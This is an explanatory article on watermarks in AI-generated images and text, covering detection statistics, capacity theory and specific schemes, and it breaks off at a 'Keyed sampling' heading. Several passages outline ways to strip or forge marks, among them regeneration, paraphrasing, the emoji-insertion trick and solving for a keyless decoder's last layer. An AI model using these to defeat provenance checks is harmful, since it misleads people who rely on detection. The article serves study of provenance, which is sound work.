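# Watermarks in AI-generated images and text: why a robust mark is easier to hide in an image

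## What a watermark is and how its detection is measured

A watermark in AI-generated content is a hidden statistical signal that lets a detector recognise the output of a particular AI system. The term comes from papermaking, where from the thirteenth century mills fixed wire patterns to their moulds to leave faint marks that identified the mill or the grade of paper. The survey *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) lists proposed uses for digital watermarks, including tracing misinformation, checking that a student wrote an essay, and keeping a model's output out of the training data of later models. AI companies mark both images and text, and the usual view is that a robust mark is easier to hide in an image.

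A watermarking scheme has three parts: an embedding step, a key and a detector. The key is a secret number that determines a pattern. The embedding step makes the content fit that pattern, either by altering a finished picture (post-hoc marking) or by steering the AI system while it generates. The detector uses the key to measure how well a piece of content matches the pattern, normally without access to the unmarked original or the prompt. In one common text scheme, the key determines a new split of the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each position, and the embedding step makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. The text reads as ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

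Some recent image systems use no key and rely on two neural networks, one trained to add the mark and the other to read it. This design has a serious weakness. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) describes an attacker who marks images with her own messages, solves a set of linear equations for the reading network's last layer, and can then forge another user's mark on any number of images.

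### What a hidden mark is not

A visible label, such as a logo in the corner of a picture, is easy to notice, but anyone with an editor can crop it out. File metadata, of which the C2PA standard is the best-known form, can describe a picture's origin in detail, but it is stored beside the content in the file. OpenAI warns on its help pages that uploading, converting or sharing the file can strip the metadata. A watermark is in the pixels or words themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that its text watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters.

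Unlike a watermark detector, a classifier that guesses whether content is AI-made looks for traces that nobody put there on purpose. Zhao and colleagues see little future in such classifiers. They say the error rates typically stay above one in a thousand, come with no theoretical guarantee, and get worse as generated content becomes more realistic. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier because of low accuracy.

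A watermark detector tests only whether content carries the pattern of a particular key. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a human made the content. It may come from another company's model, from a product that adds no mark, or from a marked original that has since lost its signal.

### An image and a text as data

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Changing one of these numbers by one level makes a difference no viewer will notice, so the key can decide which values go up and which go down without visibly changing the picture. But *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google's image watermark, reports that in black-and-white pictures, logos in a few flat colours, slow gradients and pixel art, small changes show or the mark becomes fragile.

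A text is a sequence of tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. A page of 300 words has perhaps 400 of them. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't be moved up one level and keep its meaning, and replacing "safe" with "unsafe" can make a true sentence false. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (a different survey with the same short title), attribute this to text being discrete and dense with information, so that changing just a few words can alter the meaning. Most current schemes for AI text therefore add the watermark while the model is choosing its words, at points where several would do, rather than editing a finished passage.

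It is tempting to set 196,608 against 400 and stop there, but the raw counts mislead. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and compression throws away much of the fine detail in which a mark could hide. A token, for its part, is a choice among tens of thousands of entries. What matters is how much of that choice is really open, and the measure for this is entropy, the uncertainty of a choice in bits. If the options have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

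$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. A choice between two words at 99 to 1 has about 0.08 bits, so it takes about a dozen such choices to match one coin flip. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, apply this formula to a language model's next-word probabilities and relate the detectability of a mark to how far those probabilities are from certainty. When the next word is certain, there is no choice in which to hide a mark. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a model completing "1 + 1 =".

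How low a text's entropy is depends partly on whether it is measured word by word or over the whole passage. Each next word may be nearly determined even when the passage could have been written in several ways. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) makes this argument, and finds enough freedom across whole sequences to watermark the output of some tasks where marking token by token looks hopeless. Zhao and colleagues note that papers on image and audio watermarking generally assume high entropy without stating it as a condition.

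### How detectors are scored

Take the green-and-red scheme and suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each position. An unmarked text of 100 tokens should then contain about 50 green ones, give or take 5 (one standard deviation). Suppose the detector finds 70. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds what unmarked content would give, here (70 − 50)/5 = 4. In general, with $G$ green tokens out of $T$ and a green share of $\gamma$,

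$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

If the colours behave like independent coin flips, an unmarked text reaches a z-score of 4 roughly once in 30,000 tries.

The operator has to pick a threshold, which sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly flags as marked. Even a rate of 0.1% yields 1,000 false alarms per million unmarked items.

The true positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector finds. It is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything finds every mark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector for OpenAI's text mark finds it in about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. If a platform runs that detector on a million unmarked passages and 10,000 marked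 ones, it will catch about 8,000 of the marked passages and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the others, so most of its alarms will be false. This is why people who deploy detectors care about false positive rates well below 1%.

Text watermarks have an advantage in controlling false positives that comparisons with images tend to omit. Zhao and colleagues define the false positive rate so that it must hold for any fixed piece of content, with only the key chosen at random. A detector that counts green words can be shown mathematically to meet that standard, in which case a writer with an unusual style runs no greater risk of a false positive than anyone else. The false positive rate of a neural network that reads image marks can't be calculated this way. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual shortcut of treating the decoded bits as fair coin flips was unreliable, and they instead set their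 thresholds using a held-out collection of marked and unmarked images. This works as long as the images later tested resemble that collection.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how editing weakens detection. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee model edits as replacing some of the tokens with ones unrelated to the key. Replacing half the tokens in the example lowers the expected count of greens from 70 to 60 and the z-score from 4 to 2, a level that about one unmarked text in 44 reaches by chance. A text edited just as heavily would have to be four times as long to bring the z-score back to 4.

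### Four demands that compete

*Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025) names four properties that a good scheme should have: invisibility, robustness, security and capacity. Capacity is the number of bits that the mark can carry as its message, or payload.

For images the standard yardstick of invisibility is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. It compares the largest possible value, 255, with the mean squared difference (MSE) between the marked image and the original:

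$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} .$$

Changing every value in a picture by exactly one level gives a PSNR of 48 dB, and changing every value by three levels gives about 39 dB. A higher PSNR means the marked image is closer to the original. PSNR is a crude measure of visibility, because it counts a change in a clear sky the same as one in a gravel path. Gowal and colleagues use it only to compare versions of their system and rely on people to judge whether the mark is visible. In their internal tests, team members saw the original and the marked image side by side and had to identify which was which. The team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of guessing. Text marked during generation has no unmarked original to compare it with, so invisibility has to mean that the model's writing is no worse, or no different statistically, than it would have been without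 the mark.

A mark with no payload, which can only be detected as present or absent, is called a zero-bit mark. NIST reports that most proposed text schemes are zero-bit. A payload of 10 bits could distinguish 1,024 users or model versions. The external version of Google's image watermark carries 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 5,800 colour values for each bit. Text researchers measure payload in fractions of a bit per token. *SimpleMark* (2026), for example, considers 100 bits over 1,000 tokens, or 0.1 bits per token. In practice, according to Zhao and colleagues, text marks usually carry no more than a few bits in total.

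These demands compete because they share a limited amount of change that nobody will notice. In a watermark, which NIST treats as a communication channel, the designer can use that change to carry a longer message or to repeat a short one so that it survives damage. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) examines one family of marks whose bits form a grid over the picture. The 1,024-bit version gives each bit a block of 8 by 8 pixels, while a 64-bit message on the same picture would give each bit sixteen times that area. Long messages are also harder to recover in full because there are more bits to read correctly. If a detector reads each of 136 bits correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole message right only about a quarter of the time unless some of the bits are used for error correction.

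*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), another survey, adds that a larger payload may also lower image quality and require more computation. Gowal and colleagues remark that robust marking with a large payload is trivial if the mark can be visible.

Security, meaning resistance to attempts to remove or forge the mark, can conflict with robustness. A robust detector still recognises a marked text after small changes, so an attacker can insert a few vile words into a harmless marked answer and present the result as the model's work, and the detector will still find the mark. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single detector can be both robust and unforgeable in the strict sense. They propose two separate tests on the same mark, a tolerant one for detection and a strict one for assigning blame.

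### Everyday edits and deliberate removal

An everyday edit is a change made without the watermark in mind, such as a messaging app compressing a photo, someone cropping it or adding a filter, or an editor correcting a sentence. In deliberate removal, someone looks for the change that destroys the mark while damaging the content as little as possible. NIST calls a mark "robust" if it survives typical innocuous changes and "secure" if it withstands malicious ones.

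Everyday edits and deliberate attacks call for different measurements. For everyday edits, Gowal and colleagues average over a range of likely changes. Their test set has 30 basic edits, including rotations, flips, brightness changes and overlaid text, chosen because any phone can make them and they preserve the picture's meaning. Against an adversary, only the worst case matters, because a mark can score very well on average and still fail completely against one well-chosen operation. They write that training a system for the worst case "remains largely unsolved".

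Besides making small edits, attackers can pass an image through another generative model that remakes it with new pixel values (regeneration), or have another language model reword a text (paraphrase). Zhao and colleagues treat these as the same attack in two media. They also describe an attack that works only on text, in which the attacker asks the model to put an emoji between the words and then deletes the emojis. This destroys a mark that depends on the sequence of preceding words.

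The two kinds of change are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Someone who sharpens an old picture with an AI tool may be regenerating it, and someone who has a chatbot polish a draft is paraphrasing it. Both can do this without ever having heard of watermarks. A test result usually reflects only what happened to the content, not what the person intended.

### The claim under test

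NIST expresses the common view that text is "significantly more difficult to watermark" than images. Its reasons are that text offers a much smaller surface for the mark, is more sensitive to small alterations, and is easy to edit in a way that dilutes the signal. These reasons contain two claims, that images have more room for a mark and that marks in images survive more changes, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

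Calculation can go a long way towards settling whether an image has more room for a mark than a text does. Whether the mark survives depends on which changes are made to the image or text. Spare room should help against compression and cropping, since a designer can use it to repeat the mark. It is much less obvious that it helps against an adversary, who can also alter thousands of pixel values in an image without a viewer noticing. NIST makes the corresponding point that when a text could be worded in many ways, a mark is easier to embed, but a paraphraser also has more wordings to choose from.

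## Theory: how an image carries a mark and how many bits it can hold

### A pattern of plus and minus one

A simple watermark uses the key to generate a random-looking pattern of +1s and −1s, then adds it to the picture's colour values. A 256 by 256 picture has 196,608 of these values, and changing each by 1 gives a PSNR of 48 dB.

To look for the mark, the operator uses the key to generate the same pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector subtracts the picture's average from each colour value, multiplies the result by the pattern's entry at that position, and adds up the products. In an unmarked picture the products are about as often positive as negative, and they mostly cancel. The mark adds exactly 1 to every product, because (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1) are both 1, and 196,608 ones don't cancel. If the mark changes each of $N$ values by $a$ levels, and the picture's own values have a standard deviation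 of $\sigma$, the mark contributes $aN$ to the sum and the picture contributes random variation of about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The z-score is therefore

$$z = \frac{aN}{\sigma\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{a}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 50$, a plausible figure for a photograph, z is 443/50, or about 8.9. The chance that an unmarked picture scores this high is below one in $10^{17}$. This holds for any picture, because all the randomness in the calculation comes from the key. Correlation with a keyed pattern therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as counting green words.

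Suppose someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 25, which leaves the picture visibly grainy (about 20 dB). The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{50^2 + 25^2}$, or about 56, and z falls only to 7.9. The added noise matters little because the picture's own variation already acts as a larger source of noise in the sum. The mark remains detectable because the sum includes so many values. A picture of twice the width and height has four times as many, which would double the z-score.

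Carrying a payload quickly reduces this margin. To carry 32 bits, the encoder can divide the values into 32 groups of 6,144 and add a group's pattern for a 1 or subtract it for a 0. The detector computes one sum per group and reads the bit from its sign. Each sum now has a z-score of only $\sqrt{6144}/50$, about 1.6, so roughly 6% of the bits are wrong. If the errors are independent, the detector gets all 32 bits right in only about 15% of pictures.

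Error-correcting codes add redundant bits that let the detector repair a limited number of errors. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) uses Shannon's formula to calculate how much redundancy is needed. If each bit flips with probability $p$, at most a share $1 - h(p)$ of the bits can carry the message, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. At a 6% error rate, this share is about two thirds, so the 32 noisy bits can carry at most about 21 reliable ones.

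The benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that a weak setting of PixelSeal, a 256-bit mark from Meta, keeps 98.8% of its bits after JPEG compression at quality 75. A verifier who knows which payload to expect can then confirm the mark in every image. But if the errors were independent, all 256 bits would be correct in only about one image in 22, so anyone reading an unknown identifier needs a stronger mark or an error-correcting code.

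### Shifts and compression

If someone shifts the marked picture one pixel to the right, each entry of the detector's pattern lines up with a neighbouring value, which was marked with an unrelated +1 or −1. The mark's contributions now cancel like everything else, and z drops from 8.9 to around zero. Nobody would notice such a shift, yet heavy noise lowered z by only about one point. The mark is still in the picture, but the detector has lost synchronisation, meaning its pattern is no longer aligned with the mark.

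The detector can search for the right position. A 256 by 256 picture has 65,536 possible shifts, and a z-score of 8.9 is high enough to stand out among that many tries. But rotations and changes of scale multiply the number of combinations, and each takes computation to check. Designers have also put marks into mathematical transforms that stay the same when the picture moves. According to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, a transform that is unaffected by rotation, scaling and shifting gives up robustness to cropping.

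JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, using the largest steps for the finest waves. A pattern of independent +1s and −1s has a strength of about one in every wave, but the rounding steps at medium quality are ten or more, so rounding removes most of the pattern in smooth areas.

A coarser pattern, in which whole 8 by 8 blocks go up or down together, would lose little to compression or to a one-pixel shift. However, it would be harder to detect, because the picture's own light and shade also vary mostly in large patches. In the extreme case where all the values in a block are equal, the 196,608 values count as only 3,072 independent ones and z falls to 1.1. Older schemes used waves of medium fineness as a compromise, since finer patterns are easily lost.

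### Trained encoders and decoders

Most current systems let training find the compromise. They use a pair of neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that reads it. During training, a random edit such as a crop or a round of compression comes between the two. For SynthID-Image, Google's system, Gowal and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\big[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, f(x,c)) \le \epsilon .$$

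Here $x$ is a picture, $c$ a random payload, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $\tau$ the edit. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the decoded payload is from the true one, and $d$ measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, which may not exceed $\epsilon$. Both networks are trained together over many pictures and edits. The encoder learns to put the mark where those edits leave it intact, and the decoder learns to find it after it has moved. Google trains detection as a separate task, with unmarked pictures among the examples.

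The mark that results is less exotic than its origin suggests. According to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, current encoders boil the picture down to a compact description, mix in the message, expand the mixture into a faint overlay and add that to the picture. The decoder ends with one number per bit, and its sign gives the bit. Over 10,000 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, these numbers behaved like a fixed signal plus bell-shaped noise. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore the same quantity as the 1.6 per bit in the correlation example:

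| System | Unedited | JPEG, quality 50 | Crop | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 3.07 | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.97 |
| Video Seal | 2.03 | 1.64 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| TrustMark | 3.11 | 2.67 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

JPEG compression does limited damage to all three. Adobe's TrustMark scores highest after compression but loses almost everything when the image is cropped or rotated 90 degrees.

Training has therefore eased the synchronisation problem but not removed it. When the 2026 benchmark cropped pictures to the middle half of their width and height, Video Seal and every version of TrustMark did no better than chance. WAM still read 96.4% of its bits. Its decoder makes a separate prediction for every pixel, so it depends less on having the whole picture. According to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, the older hand-designed schemes do about as well as trained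 ones against edits that only change pixel values, such as compression and filtering. If so, the main gain from training is in coping with edits that move pixels.

### Marks in a diffusion model's starting noise

A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, starts from an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture by removing noise in many small steps. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the array for a 512 by 512 picture holds 16,384 numbers drawn from a bell curve. Almost any draw leads to an acceptable picture, so the operator can add a mark by using the key to influence the draw, without editing the finished picture. To read the mark, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares it with what the key would have produced.

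Tree-Ring, which introduced the idea, writes a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise. This is a zero-bit mark, meaning it can be detected but carries no message. Gaussian Shading does carry a message. It encrypts the message bits with a key and uses the encrypted bits to set the signs of the random numbers in the noise, leaving their sizes random. Because encrypted bits look like coin flips, the numbers still follow the usual bell curve when averaged over keys.

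Repeating each bit makes the message robust. With 256 bits and 16,384 numbers, each bit can set the signs of 64 numbers. If the backward estimate gets only 70% of the signs right and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 64 signs still gives the wrong bit less than once in a thousand times. Gesny and Giboulot call plain repetition "highly suboptimal", since better codes would fit more bits into the same noise. *ShapeMark* (2026) also puts 256 bits into the starting noise, in 64 groups of four. *Gaussian Shannon* (2026) treats the whole path from starting noise to picture and back as a noisy communication channel and aims to recover every bit exactly. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, the number of bits such marks can hold depends on the size of the noise array and on how widely the scheme spreads each bit.

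Gesny and Giboulot report that Tree-Ring withstands JPEG and other changes to pixel values, presumably because the starting noise shapes the picture's overall layout. They call robustness to geometric edits an open problem, because the size of the noise array depends on the size of the picture.

With a fixed key and message, Gaussian Shading fixes every sign, so one user's pictures all come from the same half of each number's range. Gesny and Giboulot say that this makes the pictures less varied, although the standard statistical measure of image quality doesn't detect the difference. Pseudorandom codes avoid the repetition by choosing a new codeword for each picture.

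Google chose post-hoc marking for more practical reasons. One decoder can work with every present and future generator, and it doesn't have to run a diffusion process backwards. Gowal and colleagues expect decoding to happen orders of magnitude more often than encoding, so it matters how much compute decoding takes.

### Capacity in the classical theory

The correlation detector leaves most of a picture's capacity unused because it treats the original as noise. The encoder has the original and can adapt the mark to it. In a simple scheme, the encoder makes a colour value odd to write a 1 and even to write a 0. About half the values are right already and the others move by one level, which gives a PSNR of 51 dB. The detector can then read 196,608 bits, one per colour value, without the original. A disturbance of one level scrambles the message. Coarser steps would tolerate more noise but require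 larger changes to the picture.

Gel'fand and Pinsker found the general limit in 1980, for any channel with a disturbance that the sender can see in advance and the receiver can't. Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, give it as

$$C = \max\,\big[\,I(V;Y) - I(V;U)\,\big].$$

$U$ is the original, $Y$ is the picture that reaches the detector, and $V$ is a signal that the encoder chooses. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The encoder has many alternative signals for each message and uses one that suits the original, much as the parity scheme has 128 odd values that can stand for a 1. More alternatives give a better fit but make messages harder for the detector to distinguish, and the subtracted term is the number of bits lost as a result.

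In 1983 Costa applied the formula to Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, with a result that he compared to writing on dirty paper. Let $D_1$ be the mean squared change made by the mark, $D_2$ that of the later noise, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the original. A detector that treats the original as noise can receive at most $\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1 + \tfrac{D_1}{\sigma^2 + D_2}\big)$ bits per value. TU Berlin's *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)* contrasts this with the true capacity,

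$$C = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D_1}{D_2}\right).$$

The original has dropped out, so the detector's ignorance of it costs nothing.

For the pattern of plus and minus one, $D_1$ is 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 2,500. Against noise with a standard deviation of 25, an encoder that uses the original raises the ceiling for the whole picture from 45 bits to 227. Against noise only as strong as the mark, it raises the ceiling from 57 bits to 98,304. Using the original therefore helps far more when the later damage is mild. The two larger figures differ by a factor of more than 400, so an image's stated capacity means little unless we also know what damage the mark has to survive.

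In Costa's model, the noise does not depend on the marked picture, whereas an attacker can look at the picture before changing it. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) therefore defines capacity as the value of a game. The encoder may change the content by a limited amount, the attacker may then change it by a limited amount, and capacity is the amount of information that gets through when both play as well as possible. The attacker's best strategy is the solution to a problem from the theory of lossy compression.

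Cohen and Lapidoth solve this game for Gaussian originals and squared-error limits. The best attack shrinks the values and adds noise, essentially as an ideal compressor does. By their formula, this attack lowers the 227 bits in the example above to about 170. The capacity reaches zero only if the attacker is allowed a root-mean-square change of 51 levels, which is enough to replace the picture with flat grey.

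This result measures damage by squared error, so it doesn't show that removing a well-designed mark must visibly ruin the picture. Shifting a detailed picture by one pixel produces a large squared error but no visible harm, and having another model redraw it can do the same. The result also requires the limits to apply to every picture. If they hold only on average, the attacker can wipe a few pictures completely and leave the rest alone, and then no rate above zero is reliable.

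Cohen and Lapidoth also show that, for a given variance, an original with independent Gaussian values is the easiest to mark, because it has the highest entropy. At the other extreme, they consider an original whose values are all either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$. An attacker can round every value to the nearer of the two, which erases all small changes. If the encoder and the attacker may each introduce a squared error of 1% of the variance, a Gaussian original can hold about 0.5 bits per value and the two-valued one at most 0.08. Pixel art and flat logos come close to the two-valued case, as does any content whose parts can't change slightly, such as text.

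*On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, 2026) extends the theory to marks in starting noise. It treats the generator as a fixed channel whose input the operator controls. Its limit on the payload has Gel'fand and Pinsker's form, but $V$ can affect the picture only through the generator. The paper also requires that, for every message, the distribution of pictures, averaged over keys, is exactly the usual one. This perfect invisibility needs a key with at least as many random bits as the message.

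### Counting pictures

*We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) argues that the classical theory can't give usable numbers for real images, for three reasons. Mutual information depends on the probability of every possible natural picture, which nobody can estimate. Marks fail in practice mainly because of crops, rotations and warps, which move pixels instead of adding noise. Colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the Gaussian formulas assume a continuous range.

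The point about movement is the strongest of these. The point about unknown probabilities is a weaker objection to Costa's formula, because Cohen and Lapidoth extend the formula to originals with almost any statistics. Petrov and colleagues themselves cite the classical result when they argue that uncertainty about the original reduces capacity only slightly.

Their own method counts the permissible pictures. Every message needs its own marked picture, so the number of bits can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of that count. With no restriction, a 256 by 256 colour picture has eight bits in each of its 196,608 values, or 1.57 million bits in total. A minimum PSNR limits the choice to pictures close to the original. If each picture is a point on a grid with 196,608 dimensions, the permissible ones lie within a ball around the original, and the method counts the grid points inside it.

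Their number is close to the volume of the ball, which in so many dimensions works out at about

$$\log_2(4.13\,r) \text{ bits per value}, \qquad r = 255 \times 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20},$$

where $r$ is the permitted change in levels, as a root mean square. At 45 dB, $r$ is 1.43, which gives 2.57 bits per value and roughly 500,000 bits for the picture.

This figure is for a mid-grey original, whose values can all move both ways. Where values are at 0 or 255, part of the ball falls outside the permitted range, which reduces the capacity by at most one bit per value. Two different originals could also lead to the same marked picture. Petrov and colleagues estimate that there are at most $2^{10240}$ visibly distinct pictures of this size, based on the size of the codes that neural image compressors use. Even if all of them lay in the same ball, keeping them apart would reduce the capacity by only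 10,240 bits.

Robustness is much more expensive. Petrov and colleagues model an edit as a linear operation on the colour values followed by rounding, with a simplified linear version of JPEG. An edit uses up capacity when it turns several marked pictures into the same edited one, since the messages behind them become indistinguishable. A rough estimate, from how much each edit stretches or squashes the space of pictures, leaves almost 100,000 bits even under the severest crop. Since that method can overestimate, they also derive a deliberately pessimistic bound. At a PSNR of 42 dB it gives these capacities for a 256 by 256 picture:

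| Edit | Conservative capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 602,353 |
| Simulated JPEG, quality 10 | 26,757 |
| Rotation by 15° | 16,502 |
| Mildest crop, rescaled | 20,958 |
| Medium crop, rescaled | 3,013 |
| Severest crop, rescaled | 904 |

Flipping a picture doesn't reduce its capacity, because a flip only rearranges the values. Capacity is proportional to the number of values, so a 512 by 512 picture would hold about 3,600 bits under the most severe crop. That is about 27 times the 136 bits that Google's external system puts in a picture of that size.

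These numbers aren't a reliable forecast. Each covers one fixed edit, while a working mark has to survive many, often in combination, and be detected without information about which edits were made. The calculation limits visible change only by PSNR. Petrov and colleagues computed the bounds for pictures of 16 by 16 pixels and scaled them up, because the calculation becomes intractable at larger sizes. They call the pessimistic figures lower bounds in the derivation but upper bounds in the discussion of limitations. The figures are lower bounds, because the derivation overcounts the pictures that an edit can merge.

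The list of edits also leaves out random noise, but we can estimate its effect with the classical theory. For a 42 dB mark and noise with a standard deviation of 25, Costa's formula gives about 930 bits, close to the figure for the most severe crop. Both approaches therefore give roughly a thousand bits for a small picture under harsh conditions.

### Why working systems fall short

Most robust systems hold a few hundred bits at most, fewer than the theoretical bounds allow. Petrov and colleagues considered several explanations for this gap. Real marks face harder edits, stricter demands on appearance and more varied pictures than the theory includes. The bounds might also be wrong, or the watermarking models might be poor.

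To separate these, they retrained Video Seal on the easiest task they could devise. It had to hide bits in a single plain grey picture that would not be edited, and the only demand on appearance was that the pixel changes be small. Their theory predicts a capacity of around 600,000 bits at 40 dB. The model learned to carry 512 bits without error, but at 1,024 bits it recovered only 90% of them correctly. It did about equally well on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, so it was not using the extra room in the larger one.

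Much simpler methods did better on the same task. A single linear layer for embedding and another for reading carried 2,048 bits at 40 dB. Cutting the picture into 64 tiles and applying the small Video Seal model to each gave 32,768 bits at about 42 dB. A hand-designed scheme set every colour value to one of five levels, from two below grey to two above. This makes each value a base-five digit worth 2.32 bits, so the picture holds 456,509 bits at 42 dB.

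These experiments show that the ball-counting bound can nearly be reached and that Video Seal's architecture limits its capacity. Because the grey-picture schemes would fail under almost any edit, the experiments don't show that the *robust* capacities can be reached.

Chunky Seal supports that part of the argument. It is a version of Video Seal with an embedding network about 90 times as large and a reading network 23 times as large, trained on real pictures with the usual edits. It carries 1,024 bits instead of 256. Its PSNR is slightly higher, at 45.3 dB against 44.4, and it reads 99.15% of its bits correctly, averaged over the tested edits, against 99.31% for Video Seal. Its score on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, is more than four times as high, and therefore worse, though both scores are low. After JPEG compression, about 1.2% of its bits are wrong, or about a dozen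 per message. With an ideal error-correcting code, a little over 900 bits would be dependable.

This is a fourfold gain, but Chunky Seal has 1.8 billion parameters, which its developers acknowledge makes it hard to deploy at scale or on a phone. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* attributes the limited capacity of these systems more to their design than to their size. Their decoders read only the sign of each output, so each output carries at most one bit, and many of their internal components duplicate one another. A redesign that uses the duplicated components raises the capacity of the same architecture from 256 bits to 656, while still reading only the sign of each output. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* includes a variant that uses 16 shades per block instead of two, which fits 4,096 bits on a grid that would otherwise hold 1,024.

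### Larger payloads

Petrov and colleagues suggest that a mark with kilobytes of capacity could contain the provenance record itself, whereas a mark of a few hundred bits can only point to a record in a database.

In *Fast, Secure, and High-Capacity Image Watermarking with Autoencoded Text Vectors*, Evennou, Chappelier and Kijak (2025) embed a sentence in an image as a list of 256 numbers instead of exact bits. A small language network produces the numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a sentence. They report that the message survives changes to pixel values and geometric edits. They score it partly by how closely its wording matches the original. This suits a caption better than a serial number, which a single wrong digit makes useless.

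Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images*, hide 32,768 bits in a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. They divide the image into blocks and the message into segments, and put one segment in each block. On one collection of colour photographs, the decoder read 98.5% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50, 97.4% after a slight crop and 97.1% after scaling by half. At 97.1%, nearly a thousand bits per image are wrong, though an ideal error-correcting code could still carry about 26,000 bits reliably. The decoder was more accurate with shorter messages, and it made no errors on messages of 128 bits or fewer after the same JPEG compression.

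The total is 32 times that of Chunky Seal, but much of the increase comes from the larger picture. The payload per colour value only doubles, from about 0.005 bits to about 0.010. The mark is also stronger, with a PSNR of about 37 dB, and Wu and colleagues say that enlarging some of the pictures reveals traces along the edges of the blocks. They report no test of rotation. Because each block holds its own segment of the message, a heavy crop would remove part of the message.

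## Theory: how a text carries a mark and how much its word choices can hold

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, takes the opening "The weather today is cold and" and gives four possible next words: "grey" (probability 0.50), "overcast" (0.30), "gloomy" (0.15) and "cloudy" (0.05). Any of them makes a good sentence, so a key can influence which one the model draws. This choice has an entropy of 1.65 bits, or 1.14 nats if calculated with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

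Most schemes combine the key with the last few tokens to produce a seed that looks random to anyone without the key. Those tokens are in the text, so a detector with the key can recompute every seed without the prompt or the model's probabilities. In their experiments with *TextSeal2*, a watermark from Meta, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compute the seed from the last three tokens. Changing one token therefore spoils up to four scores, its own and those of the next three tokens. A shorter window would mean fewer spoiled scores, but short windows recur more often, and the watermark favours the same continuations each time.

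### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the green-and-red scheme, in which the seed determines which words are green and which are red. Suppose "overcast" and "cloudy" are green, and the boost multiplies their probabilities by 7.4 before all four are rescaled to add up to one. "Overcast" rises from 30% to 68% and "cloudy" from 5% to 11%, while "grey" falls from 50% to 15%. The model now picks a green word 80% of the time instead of 35%.

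With another seed, "grey" would be green and its probability would rise, but the gains and losses don't cancel. Averaged over the six ways to colour two of the four words green, "grey" falls from 50% to 44% and "cloudy" rises from 5% to 6.5%, so the scheme makes unlikely words more common overall. This matters most when one word is clearly right. If the right word has a probability of 99% and is red, and a wrong one has 1% and is green, the same boost raises the wrong word's probability to 7%.

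With half the vocabulary green, a 200-token text that is 65% green has a z-score of (130 − 100)/7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts scores this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which a text can reach with as few as 16 tokens if all are green. Increasing the boost strengthens the signal but distorts the model's choices more.

### Keyed sampling

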